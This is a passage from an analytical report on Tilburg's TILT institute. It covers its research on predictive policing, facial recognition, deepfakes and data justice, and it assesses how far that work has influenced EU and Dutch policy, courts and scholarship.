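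These rules do not cover forecasts about places. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System, for example, forecast burglaries and other crimes for 125-metre squares. Residents of a high-scoring square may see more patrols even though the system has not identified any of them. The score arguably relates to them under the Working Party's third test, because its use affects them, but they would also have to be identifiable for it to count as their personal data. Purtova's broad reading of personal data is useful here because it could cover such scores.

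Facial recognition, by contrast, is meant to identify people. Bert-Jaap Koops, Eleni Kosta, Irene Kamara and Taner Kuru discussed police use of it in a 2022 position paper, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. The final Act treats live and later searches differently. Police may not scan faces live in public places except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they need a national law that allows it and, except in urgent cases, prior permission from a judge or an independent authority.

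The Act classes searches of recorded footage only as high-risk, so most of its duties for them do not apply until December 2027. Treating these searches differently from live scanning is odd, because recorded footage can reveal who attended a demonstration just as well. In the meantime, the directive lets police process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

### Deepfakes and the synthetic society

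A deepfake shows an easily recognisable victim in an event that never happened. The GDPR can still apply, because personal data need not be true. The WODC commissioned a separate study of deepfakes from van der Sloot, Yvette Wagensveld and Koops, published in January 2022. Tilburg University summarised it as a warning that deepfakes could have a very large impact on society and the rule of law.

The three researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and compared the dangers with existing law. They found that the law already prohibited most harmful deepfakes, many of them pornographic images of women made without their consent. Enforcement was the main problem, because makers are hard to trace and copies spread faster than anyone can remove them. The options they presented included a ban on deepfake technology for consumers, a narrower GDPR exemption for private households and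 stricter checks on evidence in court.

Van der Sloot extended the argument in *Regulating the Synthetic Society* (2024). The book starts from a forecast by experts that within about five years more than 90 per cent of digital content will be wholly or partly AI-generated. People may then be unable to tell what is real. If so, a law that acts only after publication comes too late, because correcting one video does not restore trust in the next. Tilburg University's *News Tilburg Law School* announced an interview with van der Sloot in March 2024 on who will control the truth in such a society. The university calls his answer a "disruptive legal response", which roughly fits the earlier proposal of a consumer ban.

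The forecast is a weak basis for the argument because "partly AI-generated" could include a holiday photograph that a phone has sharpened, and a society full of such pictures can still tell what is real. The enforcement problem has much better support.

A consumer ban would also restrict lawful speech, since people use the same software for satire, for film and to hide witnesses' faces. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government that restricts expression must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. That is difficult to show for a general-purpose tool if punishing its abuse would be enough. A ban would be hard to enforce too, because anyone can run an open model on a home computer. An authority that cannot trace the maker of one video will struggle to find everyone who has the software. A ban is less realistic now than it was in 2022 because ordinary consumer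 products now include image and video generation.

Under Leenes's method, a regulator who found the same gap in enforcement would look at police capacity and the duties of platforms before banning a technology. A Dutch case supports him. In November 2023 an Amsterdam court convicted a man who had made a pornographic deepfake of the television presenter Welmoed Sijtsma, under a criminal provision on sexual images that did not mention deepfakes. But Sijtsma, who is well known and had investigated the video herself in a documentary, had more means of finding the culprit than a schoolgirl whose classmate uses a "nudify" app.

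A narrow ban on such apps seems better than waiting for the courts or prohibiting all deepfake software. The apps have little lawful use, and they depend on app stores and payment companies that an authority can act against. The AI Act's 2026 amendments include this kind of restriction on intimate deepfakes.

For other deepfakes the Act mainly requires transparency. Providers must ensure that synthetic images, audio, video and text carry machine-detectable marks. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, although for evidently artistic or satirical work they may do so in a way that does not spoil it. This duty does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity. The GDPR has a similar exemption for household activities, though the Court of Justice held in 2003 that it does not cover publishing data to everyone on the internet. Dutch criminal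 law has no such exemption for sexual images, and ordinary rules on fraud and defamation also apply to private individuals.

### Data justice and collective control

Individual rights work best for people who notice a wrong and have the time and money to pursue it. Linnet Taylor's idea of data justice starts with people who aren't in that position. *What Is Data Justice?* (2017) divides the idea into three parts. People should have both privacy and proper representation, share in the benefits of technology while remaining free to refuse it, and be able to challenge discrimination. Privacy alone can leave someone worse off, as when a migrant who appears in no register has privacy but may not receive a vaccine.

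Taylor applied the idea to EU policy with Joan López Solano, Aaron Martin and Siddharth de Souza in *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all*, the July 2022 study for the European Parliament. They proposed judging data governance by whether it strengthens public goods and infrastructure, includes the people it affects, lets them contest decisions and takes responsibility for effects outside Europe. They also considered models that give groups a say, such as data cooperatives, where members decide together who may use their data, and data trusts, where a trustee manages people's data and must act in their interest.

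These models could address harms that individual rights don't cover. One resident of a 125-metre square can do little about a burglary forecast, but residents together could demand to know how the police use it and whether the extra patrols help. Deciding who speaks for them is difficult because people in a statistical group, unlike members of a cooperative, often don't know they belong to it. The aims also conflict, since a register that makes migrants visible to doctors can make them visible to immigration police. A court also needs a claimant and a rule that someone has broken, but "fair representation" has no agreed threshold.

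The GDPR lets non-profit organisations bring complaints for individuals, and the Data Governance Act of 2022 recognises data cooperatives but gives them no power over companies that already hold the data. The right to contest decisions seems easiest to legislate for, because lawmakers could require the police to hear residents before adopting a forecasting system without settling who owns the data. Under the AI Act, public bodies must assess the effects of many high-risk systems on the rights of particular groups, but they don't have to consult those groups.

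## Influence on scholarship and policy

TILT's boldest claim to influence concerns Linnet Taylor's work on data justice. In its 2021–2022 annual report, TILT wrote that this work was central to a theme taken up by the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy, and that the work also appears in the African Union's 2022 data policy framework. Readers can check both statements against public documents.

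Universities use "impact" to mean several different things. Tilburg University's page on TILT's impact is mostly a list of clients and the reports they commissioned. A commission shows that a client trusted the researchers, and the client's publication of the report is enough to prove the commission. Citations show that other people have noticed a work, and they count for more when the citing author uses the idea or argues with it. Showing that a work changed a rule requires a law, court opinion, guideline or parliamentary paper that draws on the work, and some reason to think the rule would otherwise have been different.

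### Who orders research from TILT

The commissions are easy to establish. These are the main ones from 2021 and 2022.

| Client | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch interior ministry | 2021 | Keeping AI systems from discriminating |
| Council of Europe | July 2021 | Data protection when states exchange data on money laundering and tax |
| WODC, for the Dutch justice ministry | January 2022 | Deepfakes |
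| WODC | 2022 | The concept of personal data |
| ACM, the Dutch consumer and competition authority | March 2022 | Supervision of energy suppliers |
| European Parliament | July 2022 | Fair ways of governing data and AI |
| Dutch National Cyber Security Centre | October 2022 | Teams that respond to computer security incidents |
| European Commission | December 2022 | Fair payment for data that a firm must share by law |
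| Amsterdam's commission on personal data | 2021–2022 | Assessing data protection risks in cities |

Only three of the nine listed items are mainly about AI, so the list is better evidence that public bodies trust TILT on data and regulation in general than that they turn to it for AI law.

The Commission's study, by Giorgio Monti, Thomas Tombal and Inge Graef, could plausibly influence EU guidelines on compensation for data sharing. The EU's Data Act of 2023 lets firms that must share data ask for reasonable compensation, and requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to calculate it. The Commission had already proposed the principle of reasonable compensation in February 2022, so the principle did not come from Tilburg. Guidelines that use the study's criteria would be evidence of its influence.

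Some TILT scholars work more directly with lawmakers and regulators. Eleni Kosta wrote an opinion on data protection for the member of the European Parliament who was handling one committee's work on the proposed anti-money-laundering authority. Kosta also joined a pool of experts that helps data protection authorities with enforcement. The 2022 position paper on facial recognition responded to a public consultation by the European Data Protection Board on draft guidelines for the police. TILT reports these contributions but not whether they led to changes in any text. Comparing the Board's draft and final guidelines could show whether the position paper did.

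### AI4POL and AlgoSoc

AI4POL, the Tilburg project most directly concerned with whether EU AI law works, belongs to the law and economics centre TILEC rather than TILT. TILEC's director, Jens Prüfer, leads the project, which has 3 million euros from the EU's Horizon programme, according to Univers' *Large-scale study on the effectiveness of European AI legislation*. It runs from January 2025 to December 2027. Tilburg University lists the partners as the research institute Centerdata, the Technical University of Munich and its school of politics, the University of Rome Unitelma Sapienza, the University of East Anglia and the consultancy Visionary Analytics.

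Univers presents AI4POL as investigating how effective the legislation is. The official description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, is mostly about building tools for regulators. The researchers plan a language model that translates legal jargon into plain language, and a browser plug-in that lets people report whether they understand the laws on digital services. They will also study financial services, including credit scoring and automated investment advice. They also plan an "AI Threat Index", meant to warn of high-risk AI in autocratic states, with China and Russia as the pilot cases. The Munich team works on public understanding of the rules and on risks from outside Europe, according to its institute for AI ethics, the IEAI.

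These tools could help regulators without showing whether the AI Act protects anyone. After the Digital Omnibus, the duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, and AI4POL ends on 31 December. Unless the project is extended, its researchers will have about four weeks to observe how those duties work in practice. The university's record of the project still listed no results in May 2026. The advisory board includes EU and national regulators, consumer bodies, civil society groups and AI firms, so any findings should at least reach people who can use them.

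TILT is directly involved in the Algorithmic Society (AlgoSoc) programme through the programme's research on the judiciary. Corien Prins led Tilburg's part of the bid, and the University of Amsterdam leads the consortium. TILT's annual report values the programme at over 30 million euros, while Tilburg University puts the government's award at 21.3 million. The higher figure may include money from the universities themselves, but TILT gives no breakdown. All five universities share the money. Scholars proposed the research questions and other academics judged them, so the grant is evidence of standing among researchers more than of demand from courts.

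### Citations and the journal

*Technology and Regulation*, TILT's journal, has a modest citation record. In June 2026, its Researcher.Life page, which uses data from the citation service scite, listed 27 citations for 47 articles (roughly 0.6 per article). The same site lists about 1,200 citations for 230 articles (roughly 5.2 per article) in *Law, Innovation and Technology*, a commercial journal in the same field, and about 1,700 for 622 articles (roughly 2.7 per article) in *Information and Communications Technology Law*, another competitor.

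The gap is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. TechReg started only in 2019, while *Information and Communications Technology Law* has been collecting citations since the early 1990s. Scite may also miss many citations to a small open-access journal. Scopus is not among the indexes listed as covering TechReg in the ISSN Portal's *Technology and regulation* record, which would explain why TechReg has no CiteScore, a common measure based on Scopus data. *Utrecht Law Review*, which is also open-access and run from a Dutch university, is in Scopus and has a CiteScore of 1.2, according to Researcher.Life, against 3.4 for *Information and Communications Technology Law*. TechReg would be easier to compare with other journals if Scopus included it.

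The journal's figures cover only part of what TILT's scholars publish. Purtova's "law of everything" article, for example, came out in *Law, Innovation and Technology*. Five years later, *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* examined the theory at length and disagreed with part of it, which is better evidence of influence than a dozen passing citations.

In April 2026, Technology and Regulation listed eleven editors under Leenes, six of them at Tilburg: Graef, Keymolen, Kosta, Monti, Sofia Ranchordas and van der Sloot. Two of the others, Purtova and Leonie Reins, used to work there. The university's press, Open Press TiU, publishes the journal. Almost all members of the wider board are from elsewhere, but such boards usually advise, while editors choose the reviewers and decide what to publish.

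None of this shows that the journal favours Tilburg authors. Review is double-blind, and many university journals have a core of local editors. Acceptance rates for Tilburg and outside authors, and a rule on who handles a colleague's submission, would be better evidence. Without them, a Tilburg article in TechReg is somewhat weaker evidence of outside approval than the same article in a journal whose editors don't know the author. For example, Leenes's 2019 article on the law of the horse was the opening article in TechReg, which he edits.

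### Data justice in two international documents

TILT's statement about the Global Partnership on AI is largely right. The partnership's experts commissioned a project on data justice, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2021) was the interim report for the partnership's Paris summit. The report traces the first wave of data justice research to the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University and the Global Data Justice project at TILT, and calls their work "pathbreaking". It cites Taylor's 2017 article for the point that the debate should include fair access to representation and to the benefits of data.

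The Turing researchers devoted much of the rest to what this first wave missed. They thought it had concentrated too much on surveillance and on companies that profit from data, which risked hiding older causes of injustice such as colonial rule and racism. They also found it too Western in both the problems it chose and the remedies it considered. They proposed six pillars of their own (power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge) and planned guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. But they cited later work by Taylor among the calls for a more global approach, so Taylor evidently shared part of the criticism.

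The project used work from Tilburg and Cardiff as a starting point. Calling Tilburg's work "central" to the project is fair, if generous. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the partnership or its members, and guides of this kind are not binding. The report is good evidence that a policy project cited Tilburg's work, but not that the work changed any rule.

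The statement about Africa is harder to confirm, and TILT is its only source. The reference list of the African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) contains nothing by Taylor, TILT or the Global Data Justice project. The acknowledgements credit GIZ, the German development agency, and Research ICT Africa, a think tank, with financial and technical support. Some passages do resemble Taylor's argument. The drafters wrote that individual rights such as privacy will not be enough to produce just outcomes, and they warned of discrimination against people who are missing from datasets. But they cite the economist Amartya Sen, whose ideas about freedom Taylor also used, so the resemblance may come from his work. Tilburg's ideas could also have reached the drafters through uncited conversations.

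The framework's own effect is also doubtful. *African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa*, an independent assessment, concludes that the framework adds little to data protection and predicts that member states will probably ignore it, as they did the African Union's earlier convention on cybersecurity and personal data.

### What the Dutch government did about deepfakes

The deepfake study's influence is much better documented. The government ordered the research partly because members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, had asked for action. The minister for legal protection sent the study to parliament on 17 January 2022 with a letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2022). Arlette Meiring of the University of Amsterdam called it an important report in *Report for Government on the regulation of deepfake technology* (2022).

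Parliament then used the study to demand a new law. A motion by MP Queeny Rajkowski and others asked the government for a bill "in line with" the study's options that would prohibit making, offering, spreading, downloading or using deepfake technology.

The government refused in June 2023, citing the same study. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2023), two ministers adopted the researchers' conclusion that existing law could deal with most harmful deepfakes. They argued that people would easily get round a ban, that many suppliers were abroad, and that a broad prohibition might violate freedom of expression.

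The ministers were less receptive when the researchers found gaps in the law. The researchers had read Article 139h of the criminal code, on sexual images, as covering publishing a sexual deepfake but not merely creating one. The ministers thought it covered both, relying on the article's explanatory notes and on a March 2021 conviction by a court in The Hague, which the government had already cited in answers to the Tweede Kamer in 2022. The Amsterdam conviction over the deepfake of Welmoed Sijtsma, a few months after the letter, fits their reading.

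They also declined to widen the offence of identity fraud, because they considered other offences, such as fraud and defamation, sufficient. They thought it was too early for a law on the privacy of the dead, and that narrowing the GDPR's household exemption would bring too much law into private life. For people generated entirely by AI, they pointed to the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating.

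The points the government accepted were mostly practical. It agreed that victims had trouble enforcing their rights and planned a simple reporting point for plainly unlawful online content, to open in early 2024. It also followed a recommendation to address new social norms in public information campaigns. It supported a duty to label deepfakes, but not as a result of the study, since the European Commission had already proposed that duty in April 2021. A new Sexual Offences Act took effect in the Netherlands on 1 July 2024, but the timing alone does not show a connection with Tilburg's work.

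The study's clearest effect was on the debate between parliament and ministers. It gave members of parliament a list of options to demand and ministers an expert reason to reject most of them. This influenced policy, though probably not in the way van der Sloot had in mind when he later called for a disruptive legal response.

There is less evidence of influence on courts. In EU cases, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, often cites scholars. The University of Strathclyde announced one such citation, of Professor Guido Noto La Diega, in a case on "free" online services that the Court decided in November 2025. The Court itself rarely cites academic work. Purtova had expected it to read "relating to" broadly, as it did in the SRB case, but this is not evidence that the judges took the idea from Purtova.

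### Advisers, former staff and students

Corien Prins probably has the most direct access to government of anyone at TILT. Prins chairs the WRR, the advisory council that published *Opgave AI* in 2021, and wrote the report with Haroon Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers. It compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which took society decades to absorb. But the WRR is independent of Tilburg and the report gives the council's advice, which makes it harder to credit that advice to TILT.

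In 2023, the Dutch Research Council awarded Prins the Stevin Prize, which Tilburg University describes as the country's highest science award. The council cited contributions to policymaking as well as to law and information technology. Prins planned to spend the money on improving how government uses science. In an inaugural lecture in May 2023, Taylor similarly argued that engagement with politics can strengthen the academic community.

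Purtova, a former member of the institute's staff, has continued to work on the reach of data protection law at Utrecht. Utrecht University lists an article, written with Bryce Newell and others, that compares the scope of American consumer privacy laws with that of the GDPR. The article extends the question behind the "law of everything" to another legal system, but Utrecht can now fairly claim the work.

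The master's programme in law and technology may have more influence than any of the institute's reports. It takes in about 150 to 170 students a year, or some 800 in five years, and they can choose a course on the regulation and governance of AI. Since September 2023 they have been able to attend classes online or in Tilburg, so some study from their home countries. TILT staff also teach law and ethics to data scientists and run a course on big data and AI for working professionals. If even a small share of the master's students go on to work for regulators or advise companies on the AI Act, they will apply what they learned to far more decisions than a commissioned report usually affects. Measuring this influence would require a survey of where graduates work and what they use from the course, because intake figures only count students.
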